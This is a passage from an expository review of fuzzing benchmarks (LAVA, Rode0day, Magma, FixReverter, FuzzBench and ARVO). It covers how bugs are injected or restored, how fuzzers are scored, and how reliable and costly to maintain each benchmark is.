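Bundt and colleagues proposed that the main difference was where the bugs were. They identified each program's *main path*, the part that fuzzers reach quickly, as all the jumps between blocks of code that had a median discovery time of less than an hour across all fuzzers and experiments. They chose one hour because the fuzzers reached new code at a steady rate until about then, and much more slowly afterward.

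A bug's distance is the smallest number of jumps between the main path and the bug. Of the 204 injected bugs in the three programs, 172 (84 percent) were at most one jump away, including all 72 in *file*. The most distant were in SQLite, about 200 jumps from the main path. The fuzzers also missed a larger share of the injected bugs in SQLite (32 of 56) than in either of the other two programs, as we would expect if distance makes bugs harder to find.

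Fuzzers soon reach the code containing most of LAVA's bugs because LAVA places them along a recorded run on a sample file, and fuzzers also start from ordinary sample files. To trigger a bug there, the fuzzer then only has to meet its trigger condition.

To reach the two *file* bugs that should have been visible in these experiments, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions off the main path. Following 2020 work by Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk, the researchers expect the effort of finding a bug to increase exponentially with its distance from code the fuzzer has already covered. If so, extra computing power helps a lot with bugs beside the main path but very little with distant ones.

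Distance gives the minimum number of jumps to a bug but does not measure how hard each jump is. In most cases, AFL could not reach a bug one jump away behind a four-byte comparison until it had a dictionary. The evidence is also lopsided, since Bundt and colleagues measured the distance of 204 injected bugs but traced the route to only two real ones.

A fuzzer may also fail to detect a bug that it reaches. In the mutation study by Görz and colleagues, which altered code throughout whole programs, AFL++ reached 30.9 percent of the changes and detected only 28.3 percent of those. The low share reached is consistent with the argument about distance. The changes that AFL++ reached but didn't detect often gave a wrong result instead of a crash.

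### How much the failure proves

The comparison was unfair to the real bugs in several ways, most of which Bundt and colleagues acknowledge. First, they had switched off the sanitizers that detect memory errors. These seemed unnecessary because LAVA's bugs crash a program on their own, but most of the real bugs need a sanitizer to be detected. A fuzzer might have triggered some of these bugs and discarded the inputs because the program kept running normally, so the results don't show whether the fuzzers failed to trigger them or triggered them unnoticed.

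Görz and colleagues found that a sanitizer raised the share of changes that AFL++ detected only slightly, from 8.8 to 9.1 percent. This doesn't weaken the objection much, because their changes could produce any kind of mistake, and a memory sanitizer can't detect that a program has calculated the wrong answer. Many of the reported bugs in the Rode0day programs were memory errors of the kind it does detect.

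All 17 *tcpdump* bugs that came with a proof-of-concept input occur only when the user starts *tcpdump* with certain command-line options, and the contest used different ones. The vulnerable code never ran, so no input file could have triggered these bugs, and they shouldn't count as misses for the fuzzers.

Of the 35 real bugs with inputs, this leaves 18 that the fuzzers could have triggered, 14 in SQLite and four in *file*. Two of the four in *file* needed a sanitizer, and the study doesn't report how many of the SQLite bugs did. The strongest evidence that the fuzzers missed bugs they had a fair chance of triggering therefore comes from the other two bugs in *file* and an unknown number in SQLite, which is a much weaker result than 0 out of 50.

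Squirrel, the fuzzer that originally found the SQLite bugs, was designed for databases and took account of whether its queries were valid. Bundt and colleagues left out fuzzers that specialize in one kind of input because such fuzzers take too much preparation. The general-purpose fuzzers they used may have wasted most of their time on queries that SQLite rejected immediately.

The programs' history can also distort the comparison. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing *file* for years, and developers had fixed the bugs it found. Suppose a program originally had 40 accidental bugs, 36 of them easy for fuzzers to find. After a few years of fuzzing and repairs, only the four difficult ones are left. If someone now injects 40 new bugs that are exactly as varied as the original 40, a fuzzer will find 36 of the injected bugs and none of the real ones. The experiment would make the injected bugs look far too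 easy even though they were perfectly realistic.

Görz and colleagues describe how the same effect can lower a fuzzer's score. If developers used AFL to remove bugs before a release, the bugs reported later will be ones that AFL tends to miss. A benchmark made from them would underrate AFL by leaving out the bugs it had already found. Bundt and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that heavy testing is now normal for software that matters to security. That is a reasonable defence if the goal is to predict who will find the next bug in *file*, but it doesn't support the broader claim that injected bugs are easier to find than the mistakes programmers make.

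The result could change quickly, as another of their footnotes shows. In an experiment with FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, much-improved versions of AFL++ and Honggfuzz occasionally found three of the four real bugs in *file*, though neither found more than one in any 24-hour run. Those three bugs were still hard to find, but general-purpose fuzzers could now find them. At least one of the three was probably a bug that only a sanitizer reveals, since just two of the four were visible without one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a better set-up.

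Bundt and colleagues state that injected bugs are easier to find than real ones by median discovery time. Their experiments could not strictly measure this, because a bug that nobody finds has no discovery time. A fairer test would run with the sanitizers on and start each program with the options its bugs require. It would also have to include real bugs that developers have already fixed, not only those that survived years of fuzzing.

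The study does show that LAVA put most of its bugs right next to code that every fuzzer reaches. That finding is based on all 204 injected bugs in the three programs and follows from how LAVA works, so it would hold even if the fuzzers had found a few of the real bugs.

### Better injection or none

Bundt and colleagues wanted to improve bug injection rather than abandon it, because it provides ground truth with little effort. They called it "simplistic" to conclude from their results that injected bugs are unsuitable for testing fuzzers. They wanted trigger conditions to resemble those of real bugs, which usually involve calculations on bytes from different parts of the input, and to withstand dictionaries and tricks such as comparing a value one byte at a time. They also wanted the bugs spread more widely through the program.

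The last of these is the hardest, and one of the Rode0day challenges shows why. It had 97 bugs in a JPEG decoder, placed at the outer edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached. The bugs had no trigger condition, so any input that reached one would set it off. The fuzzers found one. The other 96 may be very hard or impossible to reach. LAVA had no run of the program that went that far, so it could not supply inputs to prove that the bugs worked. By moving the bugs away from the main path, the organizers lost the ability to tell how many of the 97 could be triggered.

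An injector could use symbolic execution to calculate an input that reaches a distant point in a program, then put a bug there. But QSYM and similar fuzzers use the same technique. Bugs placed this way would be limited to places where symbolic execution succeeds, which would favour those fuzzers and hide their weaknesses. Bundt and colleagues recognised this risk and still thought the approach worth trying. They also suggested a more modest use for injected bugs, testing one difficulty at a time. For example, an injector could plant bugs behind string comparisons to find out which fuzzers get stuck on them. Such a test would not need to resemble real software as a whole.

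Many researchers have drawn a harsher conclusion. *SoK* describes artificial injection as "generally no longer recommended" for evaluations because it tends to produce shallow bugs, and cites the study among its reasons. Some newer papers still report LAVA-M scores, but often only so that readers can compare them with older results. Each new score gives the next developer another reason to run the test, which keeps it in use longer than its quality deserves.

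## Magma and FixReverter, real bugs put back into current code

Hazimeh and colleagues built Magma, released in 2020, from real bugs that developers had already fixed, a kind the Rode0day comparison lacked. They took recent versions of popular programs, undid the fixes for a chosen set of old bugs, and added a small check next to each bug to record when a fuzzer reaches it. FixReverter, from 2022, automates a looser version of the idea. It searches a program for code that looks like a typical bug fix and removes it, whether or not there was ever a bug there.

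### How Magma restores a bug

Hazimeh and colleagues call their method *forward-porting*. Someone reads the old bug report and the developers' patch, works out which of the patched lines prevent the bug, and reverses those lines in the new version. This takes judgement, because a patch may fix several bugs at once, or a bug may need more than one patch. The same person then adds a check, called a *canary*, just before the faulty code. The canary is a true-or-false expression that tests for the condition under which the bug does damage.

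Magma starts from the newest release of a program, where the known bugs are already fixed, so the only known bugs in it are the ones Magma restores. An old release with canaries added for the bugs that developers fixed later could still contain a known bug without a canary, because anyone going through a program's history can overlook a fix. Unknown bugs may remain in either release.

A fuzzer has *reached* a bug when one of its inputs makes the program run the code at the canary. It has *triggered* the bug when an input makes the canary's condition true. It has *detected* the bug when it flags a fault, usually because the program crashes.

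Take CVE-2018-13785, a bug in the image library libpng. To check the size of an image's data, libpng calculates a number from the image's width and then divides by it. For a simple colour image, the number is three times the width plus one. The calculation uses 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest possible value is 4,294,967,295 and adding one more gives 0. At a width of 1,431,655,765 pixels, the result is

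3 × 1,431,655,765 + 1 = 4,294,967,296

which wraps around to 0, and libpng divides by zero. An ordinary colour image reaches this bug, but a simple colour image triggers it only if its header gives that exact width. The program then crashes, so the fuzzer also detects the bug.

Three of the seven fuzzers in the study triggered the bug. The required width isn't stored anywhere in libpng, so a fuzzer can't copy it from a comparison, which is how fuzzers solved LAVA-M. The fastest of the three was SymCC-AFL, which can solve equations.

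Some bugs can occur without being detected. In CVE-2015-8472, also in libpng, two records of the size of an image's colour table can differ. The mismatch doesn't cause a crash, and no sanitizer can detect it, because sanitizers have no information that the two numbers should be equal.

Canaries can distort a test. Many fuzzers look for inputs that take a new branch in the program, so a canary written as an ordinary "if" statement would guide them toward the bug. Magma's canaries avoid branches by evaluating the condition every time and writing the result to memory.

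One bug can also trigger another. Hazimeh and colleagues describe a program that copies a 16-character string into a 16-byte buffer. The zero byte that ends the string overflows into the next variable, which holds the string's length. This sets the length to 0, so a later division by it fails even though the string was not empty. To avoid crediting a fuzzer with the second bug, Magma stops recording once an input has triggered the first bug.

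A canary detects only the cases its condition covers. In another of their examples, the program divides by a × b, and the canary checks whether a or b is zero. But in 32-bit arithmetic the product also wraps around to zero when both are 65,536, and this canary would miss that.

### What seven fuzzers found

The first version of Magma had 118 bugs in seven widely used programs:

| Program | What it handles | Restored bugs |
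|---|---|---|
| libpng | PNG images | 7 |
| libtiff | TIFF images | 14 |
| libxml2 | XML documents | 18 |
| Poppler | PDF documents | 22 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption and certificates | 21 |
| SQLite | Database queries | 20 |
| PHP | Web scripts and their data | 16 |

Hazimeh and colleagues tested AFL, four fuzzers derived from it (AFLFast, AFL++, FairFuzz and MOPT-AFL), SymCC-AFL, and the independently developed honggfuzz. They ran each fuzzer on each program ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days, using about 200,000 hours of processor time in total.

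In the 24-hour runs, the seven fuzzers together triggered 43 of the 118 bugs, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. Of the other 75 bugs, they reached 31 without triggering them and never reached the remaining 44. Fuzzers have improved since, though *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026), based on 645,000 processor-hours of experiments, reports a plateau in how much new program behaviour AFL++ explores.

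Reaching a bug was often easier than triggering it. Every fuzzer reached one OpenSSL bug within ten seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average. In a comparison based on code coverage, every fuzzer would have received full credit for that bug within ten seconds.

The fuzzers' ranking depended on the program and the length of the run. Honggfuzz and MOPT-AFL did significantly better than all the others on three programs. Honggfuzz was also best on libpng, while AFL++ was best on libtiff. Over 24 hours honggfuzz was the fastest at triggering bugs, but in the seven-day runs MOPT-AFL triggered 11 bugs that honggfuzz never did. Honggfuzz's early lead may come partly from speed, since it ran the programs at least three times as fast as the AFL-based fuzzers. FairFuzz did significantly worse on three programs, including libxml2, although its creators had reported that it reached the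 highest coverage on a tool from that library.

Hazimeh and colleagues also ran the same seven fuzzers on LAVA-M. Over ten 24-hour runs, AFL++ found 936 of its bugs and honggfuzz found 825. The other five found two to five each, including MOPT-AFL, which found three. But on Magma, MOPT-AFL was one of the two best, and AFL++ was hard to distinguish from plain AFL on most programs. This is better evidence against LAVA-M than any description of how artificial its bugs look, because it shows that the choice of bugs changes which fuzzers rank highest.

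### Comparing tools on different releases

Suppose a program has ten bugs in 2018. Fuzzer A finds six, and the developers fix them. In 2020, fuzzer B runs on the newest release, where only the four harder bugs remain, and finds three. A has the higher count, but B may well be the better fuzzer, since it might have found nine of the original ten.

Hazimeh and colleagues call this problem *version divergence*. Fuzzing papers that test on popular open-source software are especially prone to it, because they often don't make clear which version they used. Magma avoids it by giving every fuzzer the same release of each program with the same bugs.

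If the maintainers move Magma to a newer release of libtiff or add bugs, old and new scores are no longer comparable, and someone has to run the older fuzzers again. Repeating the original experiment would take almost 23 years on one processor. Leaving the set unchanged avoids these reruns but gives fuzzer developers time to tune their tools to it. Hazimeh and colleagues recognised this risk of overfitting and expected regular updates to prevent it.

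### What it costs to keep the bugs alive

According to HexHive, the EPFL laboratory that developed Magma, two undergraduates without security experience restored more than 60 bugs by hand in one semester, at less than 1.8 hours per bug. For about a third of Magma's 118 bugs, the fix was spread over more than one block of code, which makes those bugs harder to restore.

Those hours did not include proving that the bug could still be triggered. Hazimeh and colleagues took proof-of-concept inputs from public bug reports where they could, and otherwise ran fuzzers to try to produce them. They got inputs for 54 of the 118 bugs. They inspected the other 64 by hand to see whether an input could reach the code and meet the condition, which is weaker evidence than a working input.

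The best fuzzer found 37 bugs, which is 69 percent of the proven bugs but 31 percent of the full list. The true detection rate is between the two, unless some of the proofs are wrong. Using only the proven bugs also favours fuzzers, since fuzzers supplied some of the proofs. Hazimeh and colleagues acknowledge this possible skew but don't consider it a problem, because anyone who finds a new proof can add it. *Maintaining Magma*, a later student project by Vaccino, Liu and Payer, reported seven more inputs that prove bugs and five in progress.

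Magma usually derives a canary's condition from the developers' fix. Developers often write a stricter check than they need, so the canary can record a bug as triggered by an input that does no harm.

Bugs also become harder to restore as the programs change. In *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*, Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025) tried to restore 32 of Magma's CVEs, all with a working public input they could find, in three versions of each program. The oldest version was close to the release Magma uses, and the newest was usually from 2024. When they reversed only the original fix, the inputs triggered 24 of the bugs in the oldest version but only 17 in the newest. Reversing the patches automatically failed on the newest version of every program.

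For the other 15 bugs, they looked for later changes that blocked the bug and reversed those too. This brought back nine more, for a total of 26 out of 32. They gave up on the remaining six, mostly because the changes were too many or too widespread. One bug in Poppler would have required reversing changes in 14 files before the search could continue.

Slightly more than half of the obstructing changes were better checks on the program's input. Others were trivial, such as adding "_p" to a variable's name, which stopped the old code for one libtiff bug from compiling. Two more libtiff bugs could not be restored in the newest version because the developers had removed the small tools that the inputs needed.

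Restoring a bug can cause other problems even when it succeeds. Two of the Lua bugs required incompatible changes to the same code, so no single version could contain both. Restoring one of them also made the program fail most of Lua's own tests. Each extra reversal removes a protection that the program has gained since the bug was fixed, so a 2016 bug may work in a 2024 release only because parts of that release were returned to their 2016 state.

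These results are based on one input per bug, so a different input might still trigger some of the bugs that the tested one did not. Riom and colleagues worry that dead bugs make comparisons less fair over time. But a bug that no input can trigger lowers every fuzzer's score equally, so it shouldn't change their ranking, though it does make them look further from a perfect score than they are.

Riom and colleagues suggest revising the set every year, dropping bugs that have become too hard to maintain and adding new ones. They counted 95 candidate bugs published since 2021 in libtiff and libxml2 alone. Restoring all 95 at the students' pace would take about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. Another option is to leave each bug in its original release and keep everything needed to build that release, as ARVO does for thousands of disclosed bugs.

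### Magma and FuzzBench in 2026

Magma is still available but shows little sign of such revision. Hazimeh and colleagues have added the libraries libsndfile and Lua, bringing the number of programs to nine. Their laboratory, HexHive, directs users to version 1.2.1 in its installation guide, *Getting started*. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded the latest change to the code as July 2024.

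FuzzBench has a similar problem, although more people depend on it. Google (2020) launched it as a service for comparing fuzzers and asked other researchers to help develop best practices. It runs fuzzers on a fixed set of real programs and mainly measures how much code they cover. Ecosyste.ms listed 297 open issues and no changes since February 2025. A year later, Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026) still used that month's version in *The Things That Count*. They noted that the project had not fixed a reported fault that makes FuzzBench sometimes measure coverage on files a fuzzer saved for its own bookkeeping and never gave to the program.

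They found several other faults in how FuzzBench measures coverage. In one case, two parts of SQLite updated the same counter at once, and FuzzBench's tools reported that a single branch had run about 18 quintillion times. In another, the results for the text-rendering library HarfBuzz depended on how the tools counted code that the compiler had copied for different data types. By the usual count, the fuzzer LibAFL led AFL++ by about 150 branches. Counting every copy put them in an effective tie, with AFL++ ahead by one and a half branches out of 21,000.

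These are preliminary results from three of FuzzBench's 23 programs, and Holl and colleagues still consider it the right tool for the job. Replacing or even checking it takes a lot of computing. Their planned experiment, with four fuzzers and ten 24-hour runs on every program, will take about two and a half years of processor time for the fuzzing alone.

Even if FuzzBench were fully repaired, tests with known bugs would still be necessary. Holl and colleagues cite earlier research in which coverage and bug counts were strongly correlated but often ranked fuzzers differently. FuzzBench can also count bugs, but it distinguishes them by the function calls before a crash, a method that Klees and colleagues had found unreliable.

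### How FixReverter removes a fix

HexHive argued that automating Magma's method would take five to ten person-years and that someone would still have to check every bug by hand. *FixReverter* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by not trying to restore particular bugs. Shiyi Wei and Michael Hicks, who worked on *FixReverter*, had also worked on the 2018 survey by Klees and colleagues that called for benchmarks with a changing part.

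FixReverter examined 814 CVEs, including those behind Magma, for ten minutes each to see how developers had fixed them. It based three patterns on 170 of these fixes. The table's last column counts bugs that crashed a program on their own in the paper's experiments.

| Pattern | What the fix does | CVEs | Bugs injected | Caused a crash alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional abort | Stops early if a value is unsafe | 155 | 6,742 | 170 |
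| Conditional execute | Adds a requirement before some code may run | 9 | 302 | 11 |
| Conditional assign | Replaces an unsafe value, for example by capping a length | 16 | 866 | 38 |

Ten of the CVEs count towards two patterns.

CVE-2017-7303, a bug in a set of Linux tools called Binutils, is an example of the first pattern. The program goes through a list of headers, and the fix makes it skip any that are missing. Without this check, the program tries to read a missing header and crashes. FixReverter recognised the check by its form and removed it, which restored a real bug. Most of the checks it matches were not added to fix a real bug. They may have been in the code from the start, but FixReverter would still remove them.

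Many such checks are harmless to remove, so FixReverter first analyses the program without running it. It removes a check only if it finds both a route to the check from the program's starting point and a later memory access that uses the value the check protects. This analysis ruled out 71 percent of the matches.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the programs on ordinary sample files and discarded the 102 bugs that crashed them straight away. Without this step, a bug that nearly every input triggers could have stopped the fuzzers from getting further. The remaining 7,910 bugs, in eight programs from FuzzBench and two from Binutils, became the benchmark RevBugBench.

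When Zhang and colleagues skipped the analysis and removed every check that matched the first pattern, AFL++ found 102 working bugs that the analysis had approved and 14 that it had wrongly excluded. The analysis also approves many bugs that may never cause a crash, because a route that seems possible in the analysis may require conditions that can't all be true at once.

### When several bugs cause one crash

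The ten programs together are missing thousands of checks, so a single input often reaches several places where a check is missing. Zhang and colleagues determine which missing checks affect the result by restoring checks and rerunning the same input.

Suppose an input triggers bugs A, B, C and D, and the program crashes. FixReverter first runs the input with only A present, then only B, and so on. If the program crashes with A alone, A is an *individual cause*. FixReverter then skips any combination that includes A, because A is sufficient by itself. If neither C nor D crashes the program alone but the two together do, they are a *combination cause*. B gets no credit unless it contributes to a crash in some other run.

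This procedure can also uncover a bug that another bug was hiding. A may crash the program early in a file, while C and D would have crashed it later. With A switched off, the program can get far enough for the second crash to occur.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly, so Zhang and colleagues tested groups of at most three. Even then, libFuzzer produced more than 150,000 crashing inputs on two of the programs, so they analysed a random sample of 664. That sample could easily have missed rare bugs, so libFuzzer's score may be too low.

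Five fuzzers had three 24-hour runs on each program. The figures for individual fuzzers are medians, added up over the ten programs.

| Fuzzer | Bugs reached | Bugs triggered | Individual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 1,763 | 545 | 146 |
| Eclipser | 1,595 | 486 | 139 |
| AFL | 1,472 | 437 | 120 |
| libFuzzer | 1,436 | 410 | 115 |
| FairFuzz | 1,356 | 409 | 108 |
| All runs combined | 1,927 | 638 | 219 |

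A bug counts as triggered here if the missing check would have taken effect, whether or not the program then crashed. The fuzzers also found 221 causes that each involved a combination of bugs. Counting only individual bugs would have missed these, which made up half of the distinct causes. AFL++ still ranked first when Zhang and colleagues included the combinations.

Of the 219 individual causes, 91 were found by all five fuzzers and 42 by only one, usually AFL++. With three runs each, AFL++'s lead of seven over Eclipser could easily be chance. Its lead of 26 over AFL looks more solid, but half of it comes from a single program, the map-projection library *proj4*. Both gaps are far smaller than the one on LAVA-M, where AFL++ found 936 bugs and AFL found 5, so no single technique seems to solve RevBugBench.

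### A real kind of bug in an invented place

Zhang and colleagues present RevBugBench as both realistic and renewable. Its bugs imitate real mistakes, and anyone can run FixReverter on another program to make new ones. That would combine Magma's main advantage with LAVA's.

FixReverter's bugs are most realistic in their form. Programmers do forget to check for a missing header or an excessive length, and the resulting code contains no strange constants or added branches. But the three patterns cover only 170 of the 814 CVEs, or 21 percent, and one pattern accounts for 85 percent of the injected bugs. FixReverter has no bugs whose fixes spanned several functions, though Magma has some.

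The places where FixReverter puts bugs are less convincing. It can only remove existing checks, most of which are there because a programmer remembered to write them, whereas real bugs occur where programmers forgot. Those places may be harder to notice, perhaps because the dangerous value comes from a distant part of the program or because two people each assumed that the other had checked it. If so, FixReverter's bugs would tend to be easier to find than real ones, even though the missing line looks the same. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two. They could have separated the removed checks that had once fixed a real bug from those that had been there all along, and compared how often fuzzers found the bugs in each group.

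One advantage of FixReverter over LAVA is that it can put bugs farther from the code that fuzzers reach quickly, because it needs only a possible route and not a recorded run. The five fuzzers together reached just 24 percent of its bugs. But without a recorded run, FixReverter has no input to prove that a bug works. The Rode0day organizers had the same difficulty with their JPEG decoder.

RevBugBench has very weak ground truth about how many of its bugs can be triggered. LAVA came with a triggering input for every listed bug, and Magma had one for nearly half. In RevBugBench, the experiments proved that 219 of the 7,910 bugs, or 2.8 percent, could crash a program on their own. The real number is certainly higher, by an unknown amount. We can therefore say that AFL++ found more bugs than FairFuzz, but not whether it found most of the bugs that can be triggered.

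Running FixReverter on new programs changes where the bugs are but leaves the same three patterns, so a fuzzer tuned to missing checks would do well on every new set. LAVA's makers had already run into this limit on renewal. Adding a pattern takes human work. Finding the first three took about 136 hours of reading CVEs, and the rules for recognising them still had to be written after that.

Both benchmarks were designed for fuzzers. An AI agent's model may have seen the same popular program in training with every check in place, so the agent could notice that a line is missing from the source code without understanding why the line mattered. Magma has this weakness because its fixes are public. FixReverter's new sets would have it too if the programs themselves were in the training data.

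## ARVO, keeping thousands of disclosed bugs reproducible

A benchmark can avoid moving old bugs into new code by leaving each bug in the old release that contained it. Someone then has to get that release to compile and crash years later. ARVO (Atlas of Reproducible Vulnerabilities) automates this for bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in open-source C and C++ projects, and by June 2026 it contained 6,138 of them. A team of experts doing similar work by hand needed about ten hours per bug.

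### What public reports leave out

In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (2018), Mu, Cuevas and colleagues tried to reproduce 368 memory errors in Linux software, 291 with a CVE and 77 without. Five analysts first worked from the public reports and the pages they linked to, filling gaps with standard guesses, such as using a Linux system from the year of the report. They reproduced 202 bugs, or 55 percent, in 1,600 hours. Another 2,000 hours of debugging raised the total to 353, and none of the analysts could reproduce the remaining 15. The figure of 368 is the number attempted, though later papers often give it as the number reproduced.

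The table shows how often a piece of information was missing from everything public about a bug.

| Missing information | 202 bugs reproduced in the first stage | 166 bugs not reproduced in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| How to install the software | 97% | 93% |
| How to configure it | 94% | 80% |
| How to confirm that the bug occurred | 22% | 52% |
| Operating system | 17% | 30% |
| How to use the proof-of-concept input | 7% | 50% |
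| The proof-of-concept input itself | 0% | 26% |
| Software version | 0% | 1% |

Reports almost never explained how to install the software, but the standard commands usually worked. Missing instructions for using the proof-of-concept input were a bigger problem. In the second stage, the analysts found that their standard guess about how to use it had been wrong for 74 bugs. The last two rows show zeros because the team counted a bug as a failure if the input or the version was missing.

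Even a complete report could mislead analysts. Three bugs reported in coreutils, a set of basic Linux commands, existed only in copies that the Linux distributor SUSE had altered, so an analyst who built the reported version on Ubuntu would not have found them. The analysts also had to correct errors in 33 proof-of-concept files.

### Why old versions stop building

OSS-Fuzz records the triggering input, the project's version and the build instructions, so its bug records have few of these gaps. But developers wrote those instructions to build what was then the newest version of their project, and the other software the build relies on has changed since.

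ImageMagick, a program for converting and editing images, depends on 15 separate components. If someone restores only ImageMagick's 2019 code, the build combines it with current versions of the other components. Functions that the old code calls may have changed or disappeared, so the build will probably fail.

Download addresses also stop working. PCRE, a library for searching text, moved to GitHub in 2021, which broke every build script that used its old address. This affects bugs from 2017 to 2019 most, because many projects moved their code to new hosting systems in those years.

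Builds would be easier to repair if they downloaded everything before compiling. Many old scripts mix the two, so a small change to a download can break a later step.

Even carefully documented builds can stop working over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examined 18,904 versions of apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android software. All had once been reproducible bit for bit, but only 15,831 (83.7 percent) could still be built.

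Containers, which package a program with the system it runs on, solve part of the problem. A finished container image stays the same for as long as someone stores it. Rebuilding the image from its instructions is less reliable. *RELAY* (2026) notes that the result can depend on package repositories and downloads that change.

### How ARVO rebuilds a bug

*ARVO* (Mei, Singaria and colleagues, 2024) introduced the collection with about 5,000 vulnerabilities. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of LAVA was a co-author. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) have since rewritten the paper and rebuilt the collection. The figures below come from the new version unless stated otherwise.

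OSS-Fuzz builds a project by first preparing a container with the necessary files and then compiling the project inside it. Its own tool for reproducing old bugs prepares the container as usual and then swaps in the project's old source code. The other components stay at their current versions, and the swap discards any changes made to the source during preparation.

ARVO intercepts only the build commands that download something. When a script requests a library, ARVO supplies the version OSS-Fuzz recorded for the bug or, if there is no record, chooses one by date. It also starts from a version of the underlying system that matches the bug.

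If a download no longer exists, ARVO checks whether the program needs it to compile. It can skip documentation tools and sample files for fuzzing. For anything essential, a person has to find a working address. ARVO then stores the address in a rule and reuses it for other bugs and projects.

ARVO then compiles the vulnerable and fixed versions and runs the proof-of-concept input on both. It keeps the bug only if the vulnerable version crashes and the fixed one does not. ARVO doesn't require the crash to be of the same type or at the same memory address as the original, so an entry could contain a different bug that the same input happens to trigger.

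Next, ARVO looks for the change that fixed the bug. OSS-Fuzz typically checks once a day whether the newest version still crashes, so it can often narrow the fix only to a range of changes. In one ImageMagick case, OSS-Fuzz pointed to a minor update of the change log, but the real fix was among 14 changes that affected 83 files.

ARVO narrows the range by *bisection*. It builds the version in the middle and runs the input. If that version crashes, the fix came later. Otherwise, that version already contains the fix. Each step halves the range, so 14 changes need about four builds. ARVO has to choose matching versions of the other components again at every step. If the middle version won't build, ARVO tries a neighbouring one, and if too many versions fail to build, it has to go through the changes one at a time.

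### Why 81 percent became 69

Mei and colleagues compared ARVO with OSS-Fuzz's tool on 100 randomly chosen bugs:

| Components in the project | Bugs in the sample | Reproduced by OSS-Fuzz's tool | Reproduced by ARVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2 to 4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5 to 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| More than 10 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 81 |

OSS-Fuzz's tool failed on all 24 bugs in projects with five or more components. A benchmark limited to the bugs it could rebuild would therefore have left out complex software, even if the original list was varied.

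Matching the components' versions helped most. ARVO reproduced 46 of the 100 bugs without it, 50 without the matching underlying system, and 54 without the repaired downloads. With all three switched off, it reproduced 34, about the same as OSS-Fuzz's tool.

The 81 percent comes from only 100 bugs, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The comparison figure is also uncertain, since OSS-Fuzz's tool reproduced only 13 of another random 100 bugs in the 2024 version of the paper.

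The success rate for the full collection is lower, at 69 percent (6,138 of 8,921 bugs), mainly because the run is unfinished. OSS-Fuzz moved to a new issue tracker, which forced Mei and colleagues to rebuild everything. Some projects, such as the office suite LibreOffice, take several hours to compile, and ARVO may have to compile them many times to find a single fix. If the 81 percent success rate holds for the full list, the collection will grow to about 7,200 bugs.

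ARVO's 6,138 entries come from 311 projects. Mei and colleagues found 1,550 duplicates among them, where one patch fixed several recorded crashes, so the number of distinct fixes is closer to 4,600. They label the duplicates but keep them, because several inputs for one bug test a repair better. Counting each duplicate as a separate discovery, however, would inflate the score.

Only 221 of ARVO's entries, or 3.6 percent, have CVE numbers. CyberGym, which tests AI agents on known vulnerabilities, takes bugs from ARVO, so most bugs in a test built this way have no CVE number, although developers have fixed them and the details are public.

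### How often the records are wrong

When ARVO failed to reproduce a bug, the record was often wrong. Mei and colleagues checked by running the input on the original program file that OSS-Fuzz had saved, and classed the record as wrong if that file didn't behave as recorded either. They found 1,519 wrong records among 10,440, or 14.5 percent (the paper's introduction gives 1,518), and removed them before calculating ARVO's success rate. ARVO has reproduced 59 percent of the full 10,440.

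Some of the wrong records describe crashes that don't happen consistently, and others identify the wrong fix. In one case, OSS-Fuzz listed a memory error in the image library libheif as fixed after a developer edited only a text file that describes the project. The real fix came almost two years later. In more than 300 cases, the newest version of the software still crashed, so OSS-Fuzz had published the triggering inputs for bugs that nobody had fixed. Mei and colleagues reported these cases to OSS-Fuzz.

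A wrong record can cause a benchmark to reject correct answers. A grader that requires the fixed version to run normally on the agent's input will reject a correct answer if that version still has the bug. An agent can also submit the right input and fail because the original crash happens only some of the time.

Datasets without runnable programs have worse problems. DiverseVul, CVEfixes and Big-Vul are large collections of code labelled as vulnerable or safe, largely by what developers changed in a patch. This method assumes that all the code changed in a security patch was vulnerable, but developers often make unrelated changes in the same patch. Manual checks that Mei and colleagues cite found that 60 percent of the labels were correct in DiverseVul, 52 percent in CVEfixes and 25 percent in Big-Vul.

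ARVO makes mistakes as well. Mei and colleagues estimate that it identifies the correct fix for 89.4 percent of bugs, against 82.9 percent for OSS-Fuzz-OSV, Google's published list of fixes for OSS-Fuzz bugs. They compared the 2,219 bugs in both collections and checked 100 by hand from each of three groups:

| How the two collections compared | Share of the 2,219 bugs | ARVO correct | OSS-Fuzz-OSV correct |
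|---|---|---|---|
| Same fix | 66.6% | 97% | 97% |
| Partly the same | 12.5% | 93% | 93% |
| Different fixes | 20.9% | 63% | 32% |

The overall figure weights each group by its size:

0.666 × 97% + 0.125 × 93% + 0.209 × 63% ≈ 89.4%

This probably overstates ARVO's accuracy for the whole collection. The bugs in the comparison had an average of 0.83 dependencies (other components the project needs), while ARVO's bugs average 4.05. With more dependencies, more builds can fail during the search, and the fix might be in more places. Nobody has measured accuracy for the roughly 3,900 bugs that are only in ARVO.

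Most errors arise because a crash can stop without anyone fixing the bug. A developer may change the compiler settings or the small test program that passes inputs to the code, and the crashing input no longer reaches the bug. ARVO then records that change as the fix.

### What upkeep costs

Mei and colleagues found only 53 distinct missing resources across eight years of OSS-Fuzz bugs. Many projects share these resources, so updating one address can repair many builds. They estimate that the manual work takes a few hours per season. By comparison, Magma needed a person to restore each bug.

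The estimate leaves out computing and unexpected work, such as the move to a new issue tracker that made the latest full rebuild necessary. That rebuild took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores, or up to 129,000 core-hours. Users avoid most of this work because ARVO provides finished container images of the vulnerable and fixed versions of the software for each bug, 12,276 images in all.

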